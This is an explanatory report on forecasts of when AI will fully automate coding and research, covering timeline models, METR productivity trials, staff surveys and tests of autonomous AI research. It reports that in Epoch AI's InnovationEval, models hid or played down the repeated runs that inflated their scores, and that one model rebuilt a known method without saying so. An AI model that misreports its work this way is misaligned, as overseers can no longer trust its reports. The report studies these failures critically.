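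Jurkovic's reasoning supports a longer gap than the three months in the table. One line of argument led to 6 to 12 months. Another compared models' results on METR's messier tasks with their results on tidy ones, and found a lag of 7 months for the longer tasks. The median was lower because Jurkovic used a lognormal distribution, in which the median is the square root of the product of the two ends of the range. For 0.5 and 18 months, that is 3. Stretching the range downwards to show more uncertainty therefore also lowered the central estimate. A lower end of 2.7 months would have given a median of 7.

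METR's November tests and OpenAI's records of real work support FutureSearch's view here. Neither measures the gap in months, but both suggest that performance on long tasks with clear tests is a poor guide to performance on vaguer ones.

FutureSearch added eight months for large codebases. Lifland had assumed that the number of lines an AI can handle also doubles regularly. Schwarz thought that changing 20,000 lines in a codebase of 500,000 might be a different kind of job, for which developers would have to create new training data.

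Cost and speed added another seven months. Epoch AI had found that the price of a given level of performance was falling about fiftyfold a year, while FutureSearch expected closer to tenfold. A thirtyfold price cut takes about 10 months at Epoch AI's rate and 18 months at FutureSearch's.

FutureSearch also added ten months for unforeseen gaps, and thought the most likely one was communication between agents. Even if a person chooses the project, the agents must agree on an approach, divide the work and combine the results. Outside the model, FutureSearch moved its median from January 2032 to November 2033 to allow for government intervention, international crises and companies that run into trouble or have other priorities.

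### Gaps missing from the list

Chess shows how a list of gaps can turn out too short. People once expected a machine that could beat the world's best chess players to have something close to general intelligence. When such machines arrived, they could do little else, and the missing abilities became much easier to see. Other missing abilities could similarly become clear after AI closes every gap on this list.

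One proposed addition to the gaps is the ability to come up with new research ideas, which matters for automating research but isn't required of a superhuman coder. Communication between agents is a better candidate, since the definition requires thousands of them to work at once.

The row for other gaps is meant to cover such surprises, but nobody has data to estimate it from. Lifland allowed 5.5 months and FutureSearch 14.7. A forecaster could base the allowance on experience by measuring how long AI took, after saturating earlier benchmarks, to become useful at the corresponding jobs, but would still have to decide which past cases were similar enough.

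The bugs, the misleading graph and the unused RE-Bench curve are faults of this model alone, and others can use the method without them. The dispute over infinite horizons affects any forecast that extends a superexponential trend, whether or not it lists gaps. In every version of the method, forecasters have trouble estimating the size of unfamiliar gaps and may miss others, which can matter more than the errors in the code. Lifland and FutureSearch used the same range for RE-Bench saturation, but their medians from the gaps model were three years apart, mainly because they disagreed about the gaps.

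titotal concluded that nobody should base life decisions on such a model, and that people should choose plans that would work under very different timelines. The AI Futures Project agreed about the plans but thought a flawed model was better than unaided intuition. Someone deciding whether to spend years at law school, for example, has to make some assumption about when AI might do the work. Both positions are compatible with using the model to see which assumptions matter. Neither gives much reason to trust its median to within a few years.

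The group replaced both models with a new one on 31 December 2025. The new model has no RE-Bench stage and combines the time-horizon trend with a single optional gap instead of the list of gaps. It starts its simulation in 2012, so anyone can compare its early years with what happened. When Lifland and Kokotajlo later graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

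## How much AI speeds up programmers, and when coding is fully automated

The AI Futures Model, which replaced the *AI 2027* calculation in December 2025, forecasts the arrival of the automated coder (AC) instead of the superhuman coder. It simulates how a leading AI company's programmers, researchers and chips produce better AI, which then helps with the work.

### Three stages driven by effective compute

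In the simulation, effective compute determines what AI can do. As it grows, the share of coding tasks AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve. Programmers and AI together produce more working code, though the tasks AI can't yet do limit the total. More code and more chips let the company run more experiments, and research taste determines how much it learns from each one. The results make the software more efficient, which raises effective compute and starts the loop again. The model also allows for diminishing returns to research.

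The first stage ends when AI can do all the coding. The next stage is about research taste and ends with the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). The model assumes that a top researcher, about one in a thousand, gets 3.7 times as much out of an experiment as the median researcher. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and AI replaces researchers as it overtakes them.

In the last stage, AI does all the research and keeps improving until it reaches superintelligence. Progress speeds up if AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's original settings, better taste was enough by itself to make each doubling of research speed quicker than the last in 38% of simulations. In the rest, progress relied more on adding chips.

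With the same settings, the new model forecast the superhuman coder for December 2031, five years later than the superexponential version of the old model. About two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. Slower growth in chips and staff added about a year, and so did counting the chips that experiments need. New estimates of other inputs added the rest.

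### Turning a time horizon into a date

The model dates the AC by estimating how much effective compute it requires. At first, this estimate came from METR's time horizon. The forecaster guesses what 80% horizon an AC would need and extends METR's trend to that horizon. The model treats the effective compute at that point as the level at which AI can do every coding task, then simulates when the company reaches it.

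In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought an automated coder (AC) would need an 80% time horizon of three years of work, while Lifland's median estimate was 125 years. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, reports that Kokotajlo cut his requirement to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. He also lowered his estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

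A rough calculation gives the effect of each change. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, so its 80% horizon was probably two or three hours. Going from two hours to three working years (6,000 hours) takes 11.6 doublings, or about 64 months at the old rate. Going to one working year takes ten doublings, or 40 months at the new rate. The lower requirement shortens the time by about nine months, and the faster doubling shortens it by another 15. Kokotajlo's median for the AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That is earlier than a steady trend would give, because growth accelerates in the model.

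### A setting that moves the date by 21 years

Thomas Kwa, lead author on METR's original time-horizon paper, found that one setting of the AI Futures Model could move the AC from 2028 to 2049. The setting controls whether growth is superexponential, with each doubling of the time horizon taking less effective compute than the one before. METR published the finding in February 2026 with a simpler model Kwa had built.

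The setting matters so much partly because the required horizon can be so long. Lifland's requirement of 125 years is about 18 doublings from a one-hour horizon. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, all 18 take as long as 8.5 doublings at the initial pace, which cuts the total time by more than half. With a one-year requirement, the 11 doublings needed would take as long as about seven. In December, Kokotajlo found that switching to exponential growth moved the AC from 2029 to 2034 with his other settings unchanged, but only to 2030 if the horizon doubled every four months.

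A physicist who commented on the AI Futures Project's December post objected to superexponential growth. The physicist argued that someone who spends a quarter of a 40-year career programming does ten years of it, so an AI that could reliably do ten-year tasks would already be superhuman. The commenter added that chess programs are far better than any person but don't solve infinitely long puzzles, and suspected that doing one-month tasks with 80% reliability might be enough for a superhuman coder. Kokotajlo replied that combining exponential growth with a shorter task-length requirement was a reasonable view.

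That view doesn't lead to a later date. Going from two hours to a month of work takes 6.3 doublings, so a steady trend of one doubling every four months from February 2026 would reach a month in about March 2028. METR's data can't show which combination of growth and required time horizon is right, which is the main weakness of using time horizons to date the AC.

### Kwa's eight-parameter model

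Kwa's alternative leaves out the time horizon. It has 8 parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33, and it treats coding and research taste as one kind of work. It predicts the share of AI research and development that AI can automate, *f*, with two equations:

*S*′ = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1 − β)

*f* / (1 − *f*) = (*C* × *S* / *E*)^*v*

*S* is software efficiency and *S*′ is how fast it improves. *L* is human labour, *C* is computing power, and α and ζ describe how much extra labour and extra computing power help, respectively. The higher β is, the faster improvements become harder to find. *E* is the effective compute at which AI can automate half the work, and *v* is how steeply automation rises with effective compute.

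The date depends mostly on the second equation. Kwa assumed that AI could automate between 25% and 50% of the work in January 2026. Software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. Raising the automated share from 50% to 73% would take between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. With the middle values of these ranges, *f* / (1 − *f*) grows about 2.5-fold a year. For AI to automate 99% of the work, this ratio has to rise from 0.6 to 99, which takes 5.7 years, until autumn 2031. The full simulation, in which growth in computing power can slow after 2029 and AI can speed up the software research, has a median of 2032.

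Kwa made several assumptions that favour later dates: that AI never automates the last of the work, that capability never grows superexponentially, and that extra effort on one task cannot make up for a shortage on another. Even so, the median stayed before 2036 unless going from 50% to 73% took more than a 37-fold increase in effective compute. A high β (0.9) alone moved the median only to 2034.

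These results look more certain than they should, because the model assumes one smooth curve holds all the way to 99%. Kwa's own forecast is less certain than the model's. Nobody can check the model against the past, since AI automated very little research before 2025. Kwa thinks AI will automate research before 2036 unless someone deliberately slows it down or progress stalls. A stall would mean that growth in chips and staff slows around 2030, and that companies find no better architecture and nothing new to spend their resources on. Someone who expects a stall can accept the model's equations and still have a long timeline.

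### Extrapolating the speed-up

The AI Futures Project also moved away from the time horizon in August 2026. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, instead gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up an AI company's programmers. An uplift of 1x means AI makes no difference, so uplift minus one measures what AI adds. The simple version of the method assumes that this quantity doubles at a steady rate:

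months until the AC = doubling time × log2((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2x now, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20x for the AC. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At 5 months per doubling, that is about 21 months, so counting from August 2026, the AC arrives in May 2028.

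This is close to Kwa's model in another form. If automated tasks take no time, a programmer's uplift is 1 / (1 − *f*), and uplift minus one is *f* / (1 − *f*), the left-hand side of Kwa's second equation. With Kwa's middle values, this quantity doubles about every nine months, compared with every five months in Kokotajlo's model. The comparison is rough because Kwa counts uplift as extra workers and Kokotajlo counts it as faster workers. But both assume the same shape of growth, so they disagree mostly about its speed.

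A sceptic can keep the formula and change the numbers. In the median case of the full AI Futures Model, the uplift is 32x at the AC. METR's trial from late 2025 supports an uplift of at most about 1.2x. For the growth rate, a sceptic could use METR's 2026 survey of 349 technical workers. The median respondent estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. By these estimates, the gain above 1x doubled about every 6.9 months in the first year, but would take 20.5 months to double at the rate expected for the second.

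| | Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift needed | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2028 |
| Higher requirement | 2x | 5 months | 32x | September 2028 |
| Past growth in METR's survey | 2x | 6.9 months | 20x | January 2029 |
| Lower present uplift | 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2029 |
| Expected growth in METR's survey | 2x | 20.5 months | 20x | November 2033 |
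| All the sceptical inputs | 1.2x | 20.5 months | 32x | January 2039 |

The forecast date depends most on the doubling time. Halving the estimate of what AI adds today delays Kokotajlo's date by only five months, so errors in that estimate matter little if growth is fast. The 2039 date uses inputs that push it later, since the 1.2x figure was out of date by August 2026 and the slow growth rate is only the respondents' guess. Still, the formula allows a much longer timeline than Kokotajlo's.

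In the full model, uplift grows a little faster as the AC approaches. The forecasters also combine the uplift method with two others, one based on the time horizon and one based on revenue. The leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the forecasters guess how much revenue a company with an AC would have. Readers of the AI Futures Project's post doubted the revenue method most, because a company can sell more AI without getting closer to replacing programmers.

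Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since one person guessed the inputs to all of them. The AI Futures Project concedes that its forecasters may have leaned subconsciously towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing. Three forecasters using the same model also ended up far apart:

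| Forecaster, August 2026 | Median for the AC | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Lifland | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

These forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

### Is a 20-fold speed-up enough to replace programmers?

A reader of the AI Futures Project's post asked why a large speed-up should mean that a company could do without its programmers. If AI did 95% of the coding instantly, the programmers would work 20 times as fast, but the company might still produce nothing without them. The project replied that AI will gradually take on more of the work until it does everything, so the size of the speed-up shows how close that point is.

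The reader was only partly persuaded, because an agent that builds one component of a programmer's design is doing a different job from one that designs the whole system from a manager's request. The reader proposed checking how much coding experience the staff had at small companies that have successfully shipped software.

In Kwa's model, automation approaches 100% but never reaches it, so an AC would never arrive. In the AI Futures Model, the curve heads for 105% by default, so it crosses 100%. Kwa finds the 105% somewhat arbitrary. The forecasters reply that if the curve ended at exactly 100%, people would always remain better than AI at some important coding tasks, which they find unrealistic. They are probably right about the long run, but the last few per cent could take much longer than a steady trend implies. The uplift method is therefore better for predicting when a 20-fold speed-up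 will arrive than for predicting when the AC will.

### METR's trials with programmers

The forecasts depend on how much AI speeds up programmers today, and the best way to estimate that is a randomised trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers to work on large open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

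The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They thought their uplift was 1.25x when it was about 0.84x. Outside experts had also expected AI to save time, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The trial is now mainly useful as evidence about self-reports. The tools are long out of date, and only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before. They also knew their code extremely well and had to meet high standards, which left AI less room to help. Becker and colleagues warned against assuming that AI slowed down programmers in general or would keep slowing down those in the trial.

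METR began another trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) found that AI cut the time returning programmers took by 18% (an uplift of about 1.2x), with a 95% confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new programmers, AI cut the time by 4% (about 1.04x), with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Neither result rules out that AI had no effect.

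METR thinks both figures are probably too low, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing. Some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand, and another finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Programmers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to report how long each task took.

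Leaving even a few tasks out of a trial can make AI's speed-up look much smaller than it is. Suppose a programmer spends a fifth of the week on jobs that AI makes ten times as fast, and leaves all of them out of the trial. If AI saves 4% of the time on the rest, the trial finds a speed-up of 1.04x, while the true figure is about 1.27x. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) uses METR's own data and estimates an overall speed-up of about 6%. Under assumptions that deliberately favour high values, its estimate rises to about 20%, which is similar to the true figure in the example.

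The trial is poor evidence against a 2x uplift inside an AI company in mid-2026. It took place months earlier with weaker models, it left out many enthusiastic users, and its participants didn't work at AI companies. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as something like a lower bound, which seems fair.

### Anthropic's staff survey

The highest widely used estimate comes from an internal survey of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic reported the results in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that describes the model's abilities and risks. The geometric mean of the answers was a 4x uplift. Kokotajlo's 2x is a compromise between this and lower figures, including Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for all research labour. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

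The survey polled about 130 people on Slack, the company's messaging software, and Anthropic published few details. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that the public cannot tell what "4x" means or how strongly Anthropic believes the figure. If the figure were true, the post's author would expect transformative AI much sooner.

Part of the problem is that people can produce things faster without producing much more of value. A researcher can use AI to make an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of a week, but might never have bothered to make it without AI. In METR's survey, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff thought about how much faster AI makes the tasks they now use it for, which would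 make their answers too high.

Even the answers about value may be inflated. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR could check public work by two of the seven people who reported the largest gains, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Respondents' estimate of 1.3x for March 2025 is close to the speedup that programmers in the trial believed they were getting at about that time, when AI was actually slowing them down.

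The AI Futures Project also used Anthropic's surveys to estimate the doubling time of uplift minus one. An earlier survey, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, had a median of 1.25x, so uplift minus one rose from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. They argued that staff probably exaggerate, but that this wouldn't affect the growth rate much unless the exaggeration had increased a lot. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower.

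The argument about steady exaggeration works if people always overstate what AI adds by the same factor, but in the 2025 trial they were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. The result is also very sensitive to the first survey, because uplift was then so close to 1x. Before any correction, the doubling time would be 2.7 months if the true figure in September had been 1.5x, and 1.4 months if it had been 1.1x. The two surveys are also hard to compare, because the earlier one covered people chosen from the 30 heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and gives a median, while the later one gives a geometric mean. Together they are reasonable evidence that uplift grew quickly, but they can't settle whether it doubles every three months or every seven, and the date of the AC depends heavily on that.

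### What eight times as much code implies

Records of output avoid some of the trouble with surveys. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, each contributor added 8 times as much code per day to its shared codebase as in 2021 to 2024. In an analysis for METR, Kwa worked out what this implies about researchers' total output. He assumed that they used to spend half their time coding, and that AI had not helped with the other half. In a standard economic model called Cobb-Douglas, researcher uplift is then

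8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

A researcher who produces eight times as much code is less than three times as productive, because code is only one part of research and each extra line is worth less without more thinking and planning.

Kwa also varied how easily code can substitute for other work. If it substitutes poorly, AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast, and researchers now spend only 17% of their time on it. If it substitutes well, coding is 4.8 times as fast and takes up 83% of their time. Researcher uplift is similar in both cases, at 2.75x and 2.91x respectively, because the differences in speed and time share happen to almost cancel when output rises about eightfold. If AI helps more with low-stakes code than with important code, the range falls to 2.3–2.7x.

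The estimate is much more sensitive to the share of their time that researchers spent coding. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people told him was reasonable. The formula gives 1.9x at 30% and 4.3x at 70%.

A line of code may also be worth less now. AI tends to write more lines for the same function, and in METR's 2025 trial the increase was between 1.2-fold and 2.6-fold. Adjusting for the central value of 1.83 shrinks the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and lowers researcher uplift to about 2x. People also write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before. For example, someone at METR redid a project's entire statistical method just to check one result. Researchers may also code with AI more than is useful because it can be fun.

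Even with all these effects, Kwa thinks uplift from coding agents at Anthropic is probably over 2x, with 2.5x as a reasonable central estimate. Nate Rush, his colleague at METR and a co-author of the 2025 trial, thinks Kwa relies too much on one number. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of it is nearly worthless, the eightfold rise is really about 2.7-fold, and researcher uplift is only about 1.6x.

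Kwa's figures are for a researcher's whole job, while Kokotajlo's formula needs the uplift on coding alone, which is higher. Even on Rush's assumptions, researchers would produce about 2.7 times as much useful code, so coding uplift would be about 2.7x if they spent the same share of their time coding. An uplift of 1.2x at Anthropic would be hard to reconcile with that unless most of the new code is useless. Kokotajlo's 2x looks cautious by comparison, at least for Anthropic. But the eightfold rise is no evidence that coding uplift will reach 20x, and it is only indirect evidence of the overall pace of AI progress, which also depends on chips.

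Better measurements of how AI's effect on programmers' productivity is growing would help more than another estimate of its current size. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and prioritise surveys of managers or productivity researchers over surveys of other staff. It also wants to survey the same people repeatedly, to compare the gains they expect with the gains they later report. To check such answers, a company could take AI away from some of its programmers for a month and measure how much less they get done. The better AI becomes, the more work the company would lose by running this experiment.

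## Can AI carry out research on its own?

Even if AI wrote all of a research team's code, someone would still have to choose the question, design an experiment to answer it and interpret the results. Forecasts of automated research in 2027 assume that AI will take over this work soon after it takes over coding. During 2026 several groups tested how close AI was to doing so.

### What an automated coder leaves out

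Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks that make up research at a leading AI company, and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far present AI automates it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, use a shorter list. Roughly, a project has these parts:

| Part | Example | Would an automated coder do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Deciding whether to work on longer memory or cheaper training | No |
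| Designing experiments | Deciding which models to compare, and what would count as success | No |
| Coding | Writing the training program | Yes |
| Running | Starting the run, noticing that it has gone wrong, repairing it | In part |
| Interpreting | Working out whether an improvement is real or luck | Only the analysis code |
| Writing up | Explaining the result so that others can use it | No |

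The AI researchers Owen interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) expected coding to be automated first, and thought engineering was easier to automate than coming up with ideas. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark similarly says that AI can now do the engineering but not yet come up with creative research ideas. Benchmarks are little help in checking this because, as Chan and colleagues point out, most of them test software engineering.

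Scientists who use AI also tend to choose their research questions themselves. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. While exploring a field, they often asked AI what to investigate. Once they were developing a specific question, they usually supplied it themselves and asked AI to refine or evaluate it. This is evidence about how scientists like to work, and AI might be able to do more than they ask of it.

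### Placing AI on a scale of research taste

The AI Futures Project classes most of the ability that AI still lacks as research taste. In its model, top researchers learn as much from 100 experiments as median researchers learn from 370. A company with only median taste could not make up the difference by adding more AI agents, because experiments use scarce chips.

The top researcher in the model is one in a thousand, or about 3.1 standard deviations above the median on a bell curve, so each additional standard deviation of research taste makes an experiment about 1.5 times as informative. Forecasters need to know where today's AI falls on that curve and how fast it is improving.

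No test measures AI's research taste, so Lifland and colleagues inferred it from simulations in the AI Futures Model. They kept only those in which AI had sped up progress by as much as METR's report on Anthropic implied. In the median remaining simulation, AI had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026, and the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) arrived in February 2027. If a SAR needs the taste of a top researcher, AI's taste would have to improve by about three standard deviations in those five months. A simpler method, which extends the recent trend in taste linearly, usually starts from a lower level and gives July or September 2027.

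This placement is reliable only if the model correctly links research taste to acceleration. If AI sped Anthropic up mainly by writing code, it could have much poorer taste and still have produced the same acceleration. The forecasters accept that their model was wrong somewhere, because it did not predict the acceleration, but they could not reach strong conclusions about where.

Experimenters can test one part of research taste directly. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases outperformed human experts. But picking the better of two ideas is easier than coming up with them, or noticing halfway through a project that neither will work. To test those harder abilities, experimenters have to give an AI a whole project.

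### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test Epoch AI ran in October 2026. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 GPU-hours, about 16 days on a machine with eight AI chips. Each had to invent a technique for post-training, the stage after a language model has learned to predict text, and beat a strong existing method. Epoch AI cut off their internet access and compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the SDPO paper.

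On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and counted only legitimate improvements. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Owen and Bye (2026) explain, in a summary with the same title, that the write-ups made both results look better than they were. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method score well by luck. On average, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true level. The transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate the scores, but Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol's left them out. A company using such agents would have to check everything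 they reported, which would reduce the time saved.

The training data for two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably included the SDPO paper, so their results could not show whether they would have invented the method. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 started to build it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, and nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper. So the models had trouble making the idea work as well as coming up with it.

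The 15% result is limited evidence because it comes from one problem and measures the AI against SDPO, a published success. Most things human researchers try fail, and a typical researcher given 3,000 GPU-hours might not have matched SDPO either. Fable 5 was also an awkward model to test, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Owen and Bye add that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse than recent ones.

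### Two questions without a score

Epoch AI's test gave agents a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent research questions with no such number. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect that the data reaching a model no longer resembles the data it was built for. One of each original paper's authors then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference.

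The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of AI usage, extra chips for experiments and open web access. They did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. This surprised the team, because nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

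The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They had no complaint about the agents' opening ideas, which resembled their own early approaches, and the personas paper got 3 out of 4 for originality. The problems began when those ideas ran into trouble. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches in fourteen hours based on small tests, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The paper's reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap".

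The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, and the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until little was left of them. Neither agent started again, although both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When the team repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent its whole budget in just over two days, but the paper had similar faults.

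Unlike the agents in Epoch AI's test, these agents reported weak results honestly and dropped attractive claims that failed. Perhaps this is because only Epoch AI's agents had a score to inflate.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in another way. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they disclose this. The original researchers also had months and far more computing power, though a shortage of resources is hard to blame when the agents left so much unused. The result is decent evidence that mid-2026 agents lacked the judgement to rescue a struggling project. It is much weaker evidence about how they compare with an average researcher, because nobody tested one on the same question with the same six-day limit.

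AI has written papers that passed peer review. In 2025, the company Sakana submitted three AI-generated papers to a conference workshop, and one scored high enough to be accepted. But peer review is inconsistent. When NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two committees, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. AI papers are also cheap to produce. If a developer submits 20 weak papers, each with a 10% chance of acceptance, there is an 88% chance that at least one is accepted, and outsiders may never hear about the rejected ones.

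### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It did not say which measurement was decisive, and most of those it published track how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. Agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. Before June they had run for less time than people worked.

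Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) objects that this ratio measures running time, not discoveries. An agent that spends eight hours on a bad idea adds a full workday to the total. OpenAI's count of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had many more chips than a year earlier, which could help explain the increase.

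Researchers at OpenAI were posting fewer requests for technical help on one of the company's main internal channels, which is a less striking statistic but a more convincing one. As far as OpenAI knew, they weren't asking other people instead, and one team had stopped holding help sessions. Researchers presumably wouldn't ask colleagues for help less often if the agents' answers were no good.

OpenAI's definition of an intern allows for a good deal of help, and agents still need it. People intervened in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The definition also includes tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but OpenAI's text gives no success rate for those. The claim looks sound for tasks of a few hours but has rather little support for longer ones.

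People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or release a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. But planning would be a small share of the text even if agents made every decision, because a decision about what to study may take one sentence and the program that follows thousands of lines. In November OpenAI still described people as central to the work, according to Udinmwen, although some researchers were by then using up to $23,000 of agent computing a day.

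### When AI has the main idea

Outside AI research, AI has now clearly supplied the central idea in some cases. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Computer scientists had looked for such an algorithm for decades. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that, by the researchers' account, the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra. The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified them.

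A few months earlier, a statistics professor at the University of Pennsylvania used GPT-5.6 Sol to disprove a 30-year-old conjecture in 90 minutes, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The conjecture concerned a standard method for limiting false positives when scientists test thousands of hypotheses at once, for example when searching the genome for genes linked to a disease.

After these two cases, nobody can reasonably claim that AI is unable to have original ideas. But people had posed both problems long before and knew exactly what a solution would look like, so AI did not have to choose the question. Success stories are also a biased sample. Nobody publishes a list of the conjectures that a model worked on for 90 minutes without making progress, so these cases reveal little about how often AI succeeds.

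### How much of AI research can a computer check?

The usual explanation for this pattern is that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, an automatic checker rewards the attempts that work, and training makes similar attempts more likely. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, notes that this method suits mathematics and coding but is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a research direction. METR's November tests fit the explanation, since its staff had to judge the AI-designed evaluations themselves and found none useful.

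Epoch AI's result fits less well, because its agents had a numerical score and still failed. The difference may lie in how long each check takes and how reliable it is. A computer can check a short proof in seconds and get the same result every time, whereas testing a training method takes hours on expensive chips and the score varies from run to run. If one trial took 30 GPU-hours, an agent with 3,000 GPU-hours could run only 100 trials, including the repeats it needed to tell a real improvement from noise.

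Agents have done much better on tasks where each attempt uses few resources. Kirgis and colleagues list several such tests from 2026. In one, agents beat a human baseline at finding settings that train a small language model quickly. In another, they did better than people at using weak models to help train a stronger one, though the human comparison was limited.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that no one knows how much AI research resembles those tasks, and that the open-ended skills they tested may not be essential for automating AI research. Much of the progress at AI companies consists of improving a number, such as the cost of a training run or a score on a benchmark. A few people could choose the targets and leave agents to pursue them. If this work took up 80% of researchers' time and AI did it instantly, each researcher would get five times as much done. But the company would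 still need its researchers for the other 20%, so it could speed up enormously without having a SAR. The rejected papers therefore give sceptics a good argument against a SAR in early 2027, but a much weaker one against rapid acceleration.

The open-ended share of research could also shrink. AI companies have records of many past experiments and could train models to predict their results, which would make part of research taste checkable. This would work best for small experiments. Companies do very few of their largest training runs, and a method that helps a small model may not help a big one, so there is little relevant data on the most expensive decisions.

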